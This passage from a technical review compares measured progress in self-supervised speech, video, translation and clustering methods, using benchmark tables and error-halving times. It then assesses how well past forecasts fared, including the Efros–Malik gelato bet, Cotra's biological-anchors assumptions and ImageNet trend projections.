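| June 2020 | wav2vec 2.0 | 9.1% / 15.6% | 5.5% / 11.3% | 4.3% / 9.5% |
| June 2021 | HuBERT | 9.7% / 15.3% | 6.1% / 11.3% | 4.3% / 9.4% |
| February 2022 | data2vec | 7.9% / 12.3% | 4.6% / 9.1% | 3.9% / 8.1% |

With ten minutes or one hour of labeled speech, the error on the harder set halves about every five years. HuBERT hardly improved on wav2vec 2.0 in this setting, so nearly all of the gain came from data2vec.

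Scale made a bigger difference than either change of method. wav2vec 2.0 reached error rates of 4.8% and 8.2% with a larger network, 55 times as much unlabelled audio and a stronger language model, which together almost halved the base network's errors. A year later, a version of HuBERT with about a billion parameters lowered the 8.2% rate to 6.8%.

These scores measure what a system can do with very few transcripts and a language model trained on a lot of written English. Without the language model, the base version of wav2vec 2.0 got roughly half the words wrong after fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech.

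LibriSpeech scores also overstate how well models trained on it handle other recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) introduced Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts, and compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. On a range of other English recordings, such as meetings and phone calls, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%.

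### Speech recognition with no transcripts

In 2021, Alexei Baevski and colleagues introduced wav2vec-U, a system that removed the need for even ten minutes of labelled speech. It cuts recordings into short units, and one network turns these into a sequence of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A second network is trained to distinguish these sequences from real text that a program has converted to phonemes, while the first is trained to make them harder to distinguish. This training doesn't require matching recordings with their transcripts. The error on LibriSpeech's harder test set was 5.9%, about as good as some of the best systems from two years earlier that had used all 960 hours of transcribed speech.

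A year later, *Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2022) introduced a second version that needs less audio preparation and lowers the error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of that advantage disappeared after self-training, in which a new model learns from the first model's transcripts. The final errors were just under 3.7% on LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings and 6.3% on its "other" recordings. This suggests that self-training had become the bottleneck, so LibriSpeech scores could no longer reflect much of the improvement in the method itself.

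The approach depends on having speech and text of the same kind. *Analyzing the Robustness of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that wav2vec-U performed worse as the phoneme patterns in the text became less like those in the speech. Wav2vec-U also needs a program that converts written words into their pronunciations, which many languages lack. Junrui Ni and colleagues removed that requirement in 2024, but their system's error rate was 20% to 23% on recordings with a restricted English vocabulary.

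### SUPERB and the move to more languages

Shu-wen Yang and colleagues introduced SUPERB in 2021 to test frozen speech features on many tasks by training only a small model on top of them. On its speech recognition task, without a language model, the original wav2vec of April 2019 had an error rate of 15.9%, and the base version of wav2vec 2.0, which came out fourteen months later, had 6.4%. At that rate, the error halves every 11 months.

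Progress after that depended on the task. Between June 2020 and October 2021, the best large network's speech recognition error fell only from 3.8% to 3.4%, a rate that would halve it in about 11 years. Over the same period, accuracy at identifying the speaker rose from 86.1% with wav2vec 2.0 to 95.5% with WavLM, a rate that halves the error every 10 months. WavLM's training mixed in noise and other people's voices, which probably helped more with identifying speakers than with transcribing clear audiobooks.

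By 2025, the main question had shifted from how few English transcripts a model needs to how many languages it can handle, so ten-minute English scores no longer show where the field is moving. A challenge that year based on SUPERB's multilingual successor used test recordings from more than 200 languages, dialects and accents. The best entry's character error rate was 18 percentage points below that of the organisers' best baseline, so this test still has plenty of room for improvement. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) still uses the wav2vec 2.0 pretraining method, but enlarges the network to 7 billion parameters and covers more than 1,600 languages. Its character error rate is below 10% in 78% of them.

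### Video features

Two tests dominate work on video. Kinetics-400 contains clips of human activities, many of which a viewer could recognise from a single frame. Something-Something V2 (SSv2) has 220,000 clips in 174 classes of hand movements, such as pushing an object left or right, so a model has to follow the motion.

VideoMAEv2, from 2023, hides most of a clip and reconstructs the missing pixels, as MAE does for photographs. V-JEPA predicts the features of the missing parts instead. If x is the visible part of a clip y, E the encoder, P the predictor and Ē a slowly updated copy of the encoder, then

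loss = | P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

averaged over the hidden parts. The network does not have to predict details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, as Assran, Bardes and colleagues explain in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

The first two columns of scores below are for networks with about 300 million parameters and come from *InternVideo Next Towards World Understanding Video Models* (2026). The last two are for the best version of each model and come from Assran and colleagues, except those for the newest V-JEPA, which come from *V-JEPA 2.1* by Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026). All the scores use a frozen backbone and a small attention network as the probe, but the probes differ between the sources.

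| Year | Model | SSv2, same size | Kinetics, same size | SSv2, best version | Kinetics, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | VideoMAEv2 | 54.9% | 80.9% | 56.1% | 82.8% |
| 2024 | V-JEPA | 69.5% | 80.8% | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| 2025 | V-JEPA 2 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| 2026 | V-JEPA 2.1 | | | 77.7% | 87.7% |
| 2026 | InternVideo-Next | 73.0% | 88.4% | | |

From VideoMAEv2 to V-JEPA, SSv2 error at the same model size fell from 45.1% to 30.5% in about a year, a halving time of roughly two years. Accuracy on Kinetics did not improve. From V-JEPA to V-JEPA 2, the best version's SSv2 error fell from 25.7% to 22.7%, a halving time of over six years. The improvement from V-JEPA 2 to V-JEPA 2.1 was smaller still, with a halving time of about 30 years.

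InternVideo-Next made the largest recent gain on Kinetics using 1.1 million videos, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2. But its first training stage also trains the network to imitate an existing image model. If that model learned from captions, part of the gain comes from weak supervision, even though nobody labelled the videos.

### Larger networks or better methods?

Assran and colleagues raised the average score on six tests by four points, mostly through scale. They measured gains of 1.0 point from ten times as many videos, 1.5 from a larger network, 0.8 from longer training and about 0.7 from sharper and longer clips.

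In one comparison of networks with 600 million parameters, V-JEPA 2 scored 74.0% on SSv2, which tests motion recognition, and V-JEPA scored 74.3%, although V-JEPA 2 was nearly four points better on ImageNet. In InternVideo-Next's comparison at 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2 led by 2.5 points on SSv2, so its method and data may have helped smaller networks.

The next model repeated the pattern. Mur-Labadia and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2:

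| Version | SSv2 | ImageNet | Segmentation, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 72.8% | 82.2% | 22.2 |
| + loss on visible patches too | 62.5% | 72.6% | 33.8 |
| + loss at several layers | 72.1% | 80.8% | 38.6 |
| + more varied training data | 72.6% | 81.6% | 40.8 |
| + separate input layers for images and video | 72.6% | 81.6% | 41.4 |
| + 2 billion parameters | 76.1% | 84.8% | 47.1 |
| + final stage at higher resolution | 77.7% | 85.5% | 47.9 |

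At the original size, V-JEPA 2.1 nearly doubled V-JEPA 2's segmentation score but scored the same on SSv2. The whole gain on SSv2 came from the larger network and higher resolution. Scores for predicting what someone in a kitchen will do next also improved only with the larger network. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 on that task with a billion parameters, while V-JEPA 2.1 scored 38.4 at the same size and 40.8 with twice as many parameters.

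### V-JEPA 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3 under one protocol

Image models can process video one frame at a time, with a probe combining the frames. Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv2, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 this way, averaging predictions over several crops of each clip.

| Model | SSv2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (April 2023) | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) | 75.4% | 84.3% |
| DINOv3 (August 2025) | 70.8% | 88.2% |

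V-JEPA 2 is clearly best at motion and DINOv3 at appearance. At the rate of improvement from DINOv2 to DINOv3, the error halves about every 8 years on Kinetics and every 20 years on SSv2.

V-JEPA 2's lead over DINOv2 on SSv2 is 25 points in the comparison by Assran and colleagues but 7 in the one by Siméoni and colleagues, who modelled their probe on Assran's. V-JEPA 2 scored almost the same in both, with 75.3% in Assran's, but DINOv2 scored only 50.7% there. On Kinetics, V-JEPA 2 was 3 points ahead in Assran's study, which was by its own developers, and 1.3 points behind in Siméoni's, which was by the developers of DINOv3. The choice of probe can matter more than several years of progress. One possible cause of the discrepancy is how the probe learns which frame came first, since an image model's features contain no information about time.

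*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced V-JEPA, reports that DINOv2's accuracy on Kinetics rose from 78.4% to 83.4% when an attention probe replaced a linear one. This 5-point gain is almost twice the gain from DINOv2 to DINOv3 in the table.

V-JEPA 2 also had an advantage in its training data, which included 168,000 SSv2 clips without their labels. *Inside-JEPA* (2026) points out that this is about the size of SSv2's own training set. The developers also selected web videos that resembled SSv2 and Kinetics training clips, though they kept the test clips out of that pool. For V-JEPA 2.1, SSv2's share of the sampled videos rose from about 7.5% to 17%. That increase alone could easily account for a gain of 0.4 points on SSv2.

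### Retraining the video methods

In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) retrained the older methods to remove the differences in data. Every method used the same fifth of a large Kinetics collection, the same network size and the same total compute. Their method, LeVJEPA, applies the LeJEPA loss to video and discards 95% of the patches in every clip, so each training step takes little compute. The last row comes from *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), published a month later, which compares its own training run with these results.

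| Method | ImageNet | SSv2 | Kinetics-400, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.4% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 51.6% | 42.5% | 40.7% |
| LeVJEPA | 61.0% | 40.4% | 44.6% |
| λ-JEPA | 57.1% | 48.3% | 43.4% |

The older VideoMAEv2 did slightly better than V-JEPA 2 on two of the three tests, including SSv2, where the published models are about 17 to 21 points apart. So V-JEPA's large advantage on motion does not appear in small runs on Kinetics clips. That advantage may depend on more training, more varied data or clips like those in SSv2. The choice of probe again makes a large difference, as the λ-JEPA network's accuracy on Kinetics is 43.4% with a linear probe and 62.0% with an attention probe.

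Kuhn and colleagues also give one of the few compute comparisons for self-supervised vision. With a medium-sized network, LeVJEPA came within a point of V-JEPA 2 on ImageNet using 4.8 exaFLOP instead of 36.4, about 7.6 times less. The two methods appeared 14 months apart, which would make the yearly factor almost 6. On SSv2, however, LeVJEPA did worse than V-JEPA 2 at equal compute, so it saved no compute there. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li et al. (2026) replace the slowly changing teacher with a frozen one and report that their method also beats V-JEPA 2 at equal compute.

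The same experiments compare video with still images more fairly. DINOv2 was trained on single frames from the same videos, with the same compute as a shorter LeVJEPA run. It scored 53.8% on ImageNet and 16.9% on SSv2, while LeVJEPA scored 50.7% and 30.4%. Training on video lowered accuracy in recognising objects by three points and nearly doubled accuracy on motion.

The newest models do better in an independent test on damaged clips. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed probe to released networks of equal size. V-JEPA 2.1 beat V-JEPA 2 on five of six kinds of image damage and lost accuracy more slowly on all six. With large parts of each clip removed, V-JEPA 2.1 got 46.1% right, while VideoPrism, a model trained partly on captions, fell to 2.7%. The models ranked in the same order on a second dataset, of kitchen videos.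 A gain that looks negligible on clean SSv2 clips can therefore matter more when clips are damaged. The first V-JEPA came close to V-JEPA 2 in these tests with about a tenth of the training data, which is further evidence that the extra videos added little.

### Translation without paired sentences

A translation system normally learns from sentences paired with their translations. In October 2017, two groups trained systems without any pairs. Their methods start by aligning the word vectors of two languages, which works because words such as "cat" and "dog" have similar neighbours in each. The system then improves by back-translation. For example, it translates a real French sentence into rough English, then trains on translating that English back into the original French. As the system improves, it produces better English sentences to train on.

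The usual score is BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human version, and b penalises output that is too short. Multiplied by 100, the score runs from 0 to 100, though even an excellent translation falls well short of 100 because it may use other words. These are results for English to French on a news test from 2014:

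| Date | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Mikel Artetxe and colleagues; Guillaume Lample and colleagues | 15.1 |
| April 2018 | Lample and colleagues, phrase-based | 28.1 |
| January 2019 | XLM | 33.4 |
| February 2019 | Artetxe and colleagues, hybrid | 36.2 |
| May 2019 | MASS | 37.5 |

That is a gain of about 15 points a year. The original transformer, which learned from millions of sentence pairs, scored 41.8 in 2017, and the gap to that score halved every seven months. The last step in the table is less certain than the others. Matt Post showed in 2018 that common ways of calculating BLEU can give scores up to 1.8 points apart, which is more than the difference between the last two systems.

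English and French are a favourable pair because they share an alphabet and related vocabulary, and there are huge amounts of similar news text in both. Two studies from April 2020 tested harder pairs. In one of them, *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Yunsu Kim, Miguel Graça and Hermann Ney ran ten translation tasks. Scores for Kazakh and Gujarati were around 2 or lower, too low for the output to be usable. In every experiment, a system that learned from only 50,000 sentence pairs beat the best unsupervised one.

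Kelly Marchisio, Kevin Duh and Philipp Koehn, in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, found that translation quality dropped quickly when the two languages' texts covered different subjects, and that different scripts also lowered it. The random starting values of the word vectors could change the result dramatically. The method therefore worked worst for languages with little text, where paired sentences are hardest to find, and the rapid improvement on English-French is almost no guide to its performance on them.

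Large multilingual models have since changed the practical question to how to translate a language without paired sentences of its own, and few people still insist on using no pairs at all. In 2022, Google added 24 languages to its translation service using only single-language text for each of them, but the model had also learned from paired sentences in many other languages and could apply what it had learned there.

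General language models are even harder to classify as supervised or unsupervised. In 2021, Jesse Michael Han and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate training examples for itself and reported 42.1 BLEU on the English-French test, above every system in the table. Whether this counts as unsupervised depends on what was in GPT-3's training text. Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues searched the training text of PaLM, a similar model from Google, and found over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages, none of them included deliberately.

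Even a small number of translated sentence pairs can improve translation. Researchers reported in 2023 that a language model could learn to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book. Seth Aycock and colleagues re-tested this in 2024 and found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences, not its explanations of grammar.

### Clustering images

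Researchers score a clustering method by matching each of its groups to one class, choosing the matches that give the most correct answers. They use labels only at this final step. The most common test, CIFAR-10, contains small pictures in ten classes, such as ships and frogs.

| Date | Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Source of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | k-means | 22.9% | | Raw pixels |
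| July 2018 | IIC | 61.7% | | Learned while clustering |
| May 2020 | SCAN | 88.3% | 39.9% | Contrastive pretraining |
| March 2023 | TEMI | | 61.6% | Self-supervised vision transformer |
| June 2024 | TURTLE | over 99% | 72.9% | CLIP and DINOv2 |

On CIFAR-10, clustering error halved in 13 months between IIC and SCAN and roughly every year after that. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it took about three and a half years to halve between SCAN and TURTLE.

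Wouter Van Gansbeke and colleagues, who developed SCAN, measured how much of their result came from pretraining. Running k-means, one of the oldest clustering methods, on features from SimCLR gave an average accuracy of 65.9% on CIFAR-10. Their new clustering loss raised this to 81.8%, and a final round of training on the network's own most confident answers brought it to 87.6%. The features account for 43 of the 65 points gained over raw pixels, or about two thirds.

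The share is probably larger for the newest results. TURTLE searches for a division of the images that simple classifiers can easily reproduce from CLIP and DINOv2 features, without training a backbone. CLIP learned from captions, so TURTLE's score is partly a result of weakly supervised learning. TEMI's 61.6% is the better measure of progress without human descriptions.

These tests are also easier than sorting a real collection. Researchers usually give the method the number of classes to find, and the benchmark's classes are nearly equal in size. Someone with a million unsorted photographs doesn't know how many groups there are or how large each one is.

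### Re-testing generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images by training a generator and a discriminator against each other, as wav2vec-U does with its two networks. By 2017, researchers had published many new losses for GANs, most of which scored better than the 2014 original. Mario Lucic and colleagues tested seven versions under equal conditions in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018).

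They used the same architecture for most versions. They trained each version on four image collections, with 100 random combinations of settings per collection, for a total of 2,800 training runs before any repeats. They then retrained the best combinations with different random starting values. Their main score, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

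With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores, and the study found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the original GAN with its standard "non-saturating" loss. One successor, WGAN-GP, did much better than the original on photographs of celebrities (30.0 against 55.0) but much worse on handwritten digits (20.3 against 6.8). A weaker version could beat a stronger one with a larger tuning budget. Much of the progress reported in those years may therefore have come from longer searches for good settings, as happened later with optimisers for language models.

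### Re-testing disentangled representations

Francesco Locatello and colleagues examined another popular goal, disentangled representations, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers changes with only one property of the image, such as an object's size or colour. Researchers had claimed that several methods achieved this without labels, mainly by pushing the numbers to be statistically independent.

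The first result is a proof that independence can't be enough. Suppose that size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new numbers

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes size with brightness. A model using u and v can generate exactly the same images as one using z₁ and z₂, so no amount of unlabelled images can show which is right. A method can succeed only if its design or the data favours the properties people care about.

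The researchers then tested this in practice by training more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, six strengths of the extra loss term, 50 random starting points and seven datasets, and scored the results with six published measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, and a good run of a poor method often scored higher than a bad run of a good one.

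They also could not find a reliable way to pick the good runs without labels. They found no clear evidence that disentangled features let a later classifier learn from fewer examples, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting such features.

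## How well have forecasts of this progress done?

Most of the few forecasts old enough to check predicted the direction of progress correctly but misjudged its speed. In 2014, Alexei Efros bet that unsupervised pretraining would match ImageNet labels at object detection within a year, but it took at least four. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra assumed a slower rate of algorithmic improvement than nearly all those researchers have measured since. Simple projections of the ImageNet trend from 2023 to 2025 are all too high, by up to ten points.

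### The gelato bet

Efros and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, made their bet soon after the release of R-CNN, a system for finding objects in photographs that Malik had helped develop. Its network first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained on Pascal VOC, a smaller detection dataset. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2014) reported a mean average precision of 53.3% on the 2012 version of Pascal VOC, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best.

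In *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised! (almost) 10 Years Later*, Efros (2023) recalls his surprise that pretraining on ImageNet helped at all on Pascal VOC, since the two datasets have such different labels. He wondered whether the network needed the labels or just the extra pictures. Malik promised him a gelato if, by 23 September 2015, any method could match R-CNN on Pascal VOC without extra human annotations for pretraining.

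Efros lost, though he helped with one of the first serious attempts. Doersch (2015), working with Efros and Gupta, pretrained a network to predict the relative position of two image patches. In R-CNN, it did significantly better than a network that started from random values. These are the average precision scores on the 2007 version of Pascal VOC:

| Network | No pretraining | Patch task | ImageNet labels | Patch task's share of the labels' gain |
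|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN's original type | 40.7 | 46.3 | 54.2 | 41% |
| Same, with rescaled starting values | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 49% |
| VGG, a larger network | 42.4 | 61.7 | 68.6 | 74% |

Taken literally, the terms required only R-CNN's score of 54.2, and the VGG network scored well above that, at 61.7. But the same network scored 68.6 with the labels, so this result doesn't show that labels are unnecessary for pretraining.

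Self-supervised pretraining took until 2019 or 2020 to match supervised pretraining in a fair comparison. Goyal and colleagues reported in August 2019 that self-supervised pretraining on up to 100 million images could largely match or even exceed supervised pretraining on several tasks, including object detection. By March 2020, four and a half years after the bet's deadline, MoCo v2 was clearly ahead on Pascal VOC with an ordinary ResNet-50 (57.4 against 53.5). It learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels, which suggests that the pictures were enough once the method was good enough. In his talk, Efros calls the choice of image alterations a form of supervision in itself, although the bet, which ruled out annotations, allowed such choices.

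### Cotra's halving time

Cotra wrote her 2020 report on "biological anchors" while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then forecast when a developer could afford to train one, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms.

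She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total improvement at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. She lengthened it because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark, which they can't do for a model that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model.

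Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this assumption with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave answers about ImageNet training that imply a halving time of 1.6 years from 2024 to 2030. The table compares both with measured rates from earlier sections.

| Forecast or measurement | Halving time | Yearly factor |
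|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5 |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Image classifiers, Epoch AI's 2022 estimate | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Language models, loss on standard texts | 8 months | 2.8 |
| Language models, NanoGPT speedrun | 18 months | 1.6 |

Her range is slower than all four measurements, but it includes the factor of 1.24 a year that Patel and Han found for newer model recipes trained on the same data. If "algorithmic progress" excludes better data, her assumption may have been about right for small models.

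*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, is much more critical of her forecast. It puts her assumed rate of algorithmic progress at about 30% a year and the true rate at 200%, but finds that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. With all the factors combined, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap.

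The size of her error depends on the measured rate, which is disputed. Her forecast of 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 over five years. A rate of 3 times a year gives a factor of 243, about 65 times her forecast, while a rate of 1.6 times a year gives 10.5, less than 3 times her forecast. The retrospective treats the rate of 3 as settled, although the interval for the underlying estimate runs from 1.5 to 64.

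Her adjustment for narrow benchmarks also went in the wrong direction, according to Astral Codex Ten. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so researchers had already made the simple improvements, while many remained to be made in frontier AI. A fixed, easy target also can't reveal methods whose advantage appears only with much more compute. But leaving Hernandez and Brown's rate unadjusted would have closed only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.

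When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, the results of Cotra's model did not change significantly. This is compatible with the large effect the assumption had here, because Hadshar tested a much smaller change. Hers alters five years of progress by a factor of about 2.4, while going from a factor of 1.3 a year to a factor of 3 alters it by a factor of 65.

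Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She described her forecasts of algorithms, hardware and spending as simple trendlines that she hadn't thought about much. She now wanted to model progress as depending on research investment, which she expected to rise above its historical trend, and on AI systems taking over part of the work. Much of the shift in her median date came from other changes, especially a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

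*Takeoff speeds update* similarly revises a later model by Tom Davidson, using recent data to move its date for full economic automation from around 2040 to 2030. Neither new date has been tested yet, so the revisions show how sensitive such models are to their inputs, but not that the new forecasts are better.

### Projecting the ImageNet trend to 2025

The ImageNet record allows a cleaner test. Suppose a forecaster in April 2023 had only the linear-probe record up to DINOv2's 86.5% and wanted to predict the best score of August 2025. Most simply, the forecaster could extend a straight line through the accuracies. Alternatively, they could assume that the error keeps halving at a steady rate, toward either zero or a floor that no model can get below.

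With a floor f, the projected error is

error in 2025 = f + (13.5 − f) × [(13.5 − f)/(e₀ − f)]^(2.33/t)

Here e₀ is the error at the start of the trend, t is the number of years from then to April 2023, and 2.33 is the number of years from April 2023 to August 2025. The table uses two starting points: MoCo's widest network (November 2019, 31.4% error) and SimCLRv2 (June 2020, 20.2% error).

| Assumption | Trend from November 2019 | Trend from June 2020 |
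|---|---|---|
| Straight line in accuracy | 98.7% | 92.0% |
| Error halves steadily, no ceiling | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Ceiling at 95% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Ceiling at 92% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Ceiling at 90% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| Observed (DINOv3) | 88.4% | 88.4% |

All ten projections are too high. The straight line from 2019 is the worst and would have passed 100% around November 2025. A rising straight line eventually predicts an impossible score when the scale has a maximum, and it usually goes wrong well before then. Projections that assume the error keeps halving avoid impossible scores but still overshoot by 2 to 4 points.

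A forecaster in 2023 had no firm reason to choose a ceiling of 90% over 92% or 95%. The 90% ceiling is also less accurate than it looks, because DINOv2 scored 87.3% under the protocol that gave DINOv3 its 88.4%. The real gain was therefore about 1.1 points, while the best projection predicts 2.0.

The starting date matters about as much as the ceiling. Data starting in November 2019 include the seven months in which the error fell by a third, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that such a fast drop wouldn't happen again. With so few data points, a forecaster can get almost any answer between 88% and 99% from reasonable-looking choices.

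Even a correct forecast of the record would have missed much of the progress in image features, such as DINOv3's large gains on unusual photographs. Progress can also mean reaching about the same score with a smaller network. OpenCodePapers lists 81.0% for a MoCo v3 network with 304 million parameters in April 2021, and 81.1% two years later for a DINOv2 network that has 21 million parameters and was distilled from a larger one.

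### Three years of language progress at different rates

Unlike an accuracy score, the compute needed to train a language model isn't capped at 100%, so it is more natural to assume that it changes by a constant factor each year. But after a few years, a small difference in that factor makes a large difference in the forecast.

The table projects three rates over three years, with Cotra's assumption for comparison. A factor of 1.6 a year comes from tests on fixed text, 3 is close to the rate for loss on standard texts, and 10 is Anson Ho's guess for all training. The last column shows the loss that each gain would allow in three years with the same compute as the earlier example, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. That model's loss is now 2.131, using the corrected Chinchilla constants.

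| Yearly factor | Gain after three years | Compute to match a run of 10^24 FLOP | Loss at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra) | 2.2 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.09 |
| 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^21 | 1.91 |

The three measured or guessed rates differ about 240-fold in compute after three years, but by only 0.15 in loss. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the loss and still have little idea how much compute a rival will need to catch up. (The last row is only an illustration, because Ho's guess includes post-training, which needn't lower the loss on ordinary text at all.)

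The full uncertainty is larger still. Ho's 80% interval in his article for Epoch AI runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over three years. A single projection at 10 times a year leaves out nearly all of that range. Marius Hobbhahn made the same criticism of Cotra's model, which used one fixed value for algorithmic progress. A range would have shown how much the model's results depended on that value.

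The right rate also depends on what is being forecast. For the loss of a small model on fixed text, 1.6 is the best-supported rate. The catch-up rates, most of which are 10 or higher, suit forecasts of how cheaply someone could copy an existing model.

### What could break the trend

Developers could run short of fresh text. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes about 0.3 × D² FLOP. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion publicly available tokens, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 used roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest runs would have reached this limit in early 2023.

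Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly expected a shortage of data to keep models small and hold down spending. Others pointed out that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Hadshar reports that the actual cost had exceeded this by 2023.

The limit on text was less strict than it seemed, because the estimate left out audio transcripts and private messages, and developers can repeat text or generate more of it. But text could still run short later. The tokens needed grow with the square root of compute, so ten times as much text supports a hundred times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in text postpones the shortage by just over three years.

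Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in compute will start to slow in about four years. If the gains from better methods depend on scale, this would slow measured algorithmic progress too. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the new method's advantage would grow by 15% a year instead of 32% if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling.

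Developers could also move compute from pretraining to post-training. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold in a year while the share for pretraining falls from 90% to 50%. Its pretraining compute then grows only 2.2-fold. If total compute grows fourfold again the next year and the share stays at 50%, pretraining compute also grows fourfold, so the slowdown is temporary. To hold pretraining compute constant, the company would have to cut the share to about 22% after one year and 6% after two.

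### Are pretraining gains slowing?

The case for a slowdown is mainly about inputs, because training compute grew little in the year before Ho's Epoch AI article. If pretraining runs have stopped growing, further improvement must come from better data, better methods or post-training. Test scores could then keep rising while pretraining contributes less and less.

The opposing view is that the old trends have continued. Astral Codex Ten writes that the scaling laws have mostly held since 2020 and that no new paradigm has replaced them. Scher's comparison of two Qwen models and Patel and Han's experiments also suggest that pretraining improved up to 2025, though the comparison covers only one hand-picked pair and the experiments used small models.

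On this evidence, pretraining efficiency probably still improved in 2025, while the growth of pretraining runs may well have slowed, so both sides could be right, one about efficiency and the other about scale. Current data don't show how fast efficiency is improving now, because the main estimate based on loss ends in 2023 and the later ones include gains from post-training. A better test would compare each year's models before post-training, on the same newly written text and with known training compute.

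Forecasts of AI progress in general have been no more stable. In 2025, Redwood Research published a forecast that lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then predicted that progress in 2026 would be faster than in 2025, reversing an earlier expectation that it would be slightly slower. One reason was that AI models could complete far longer software tasks than expected when the results were easy to check. Their time horizons on such tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's tests, compared with the expected 4 times or so.
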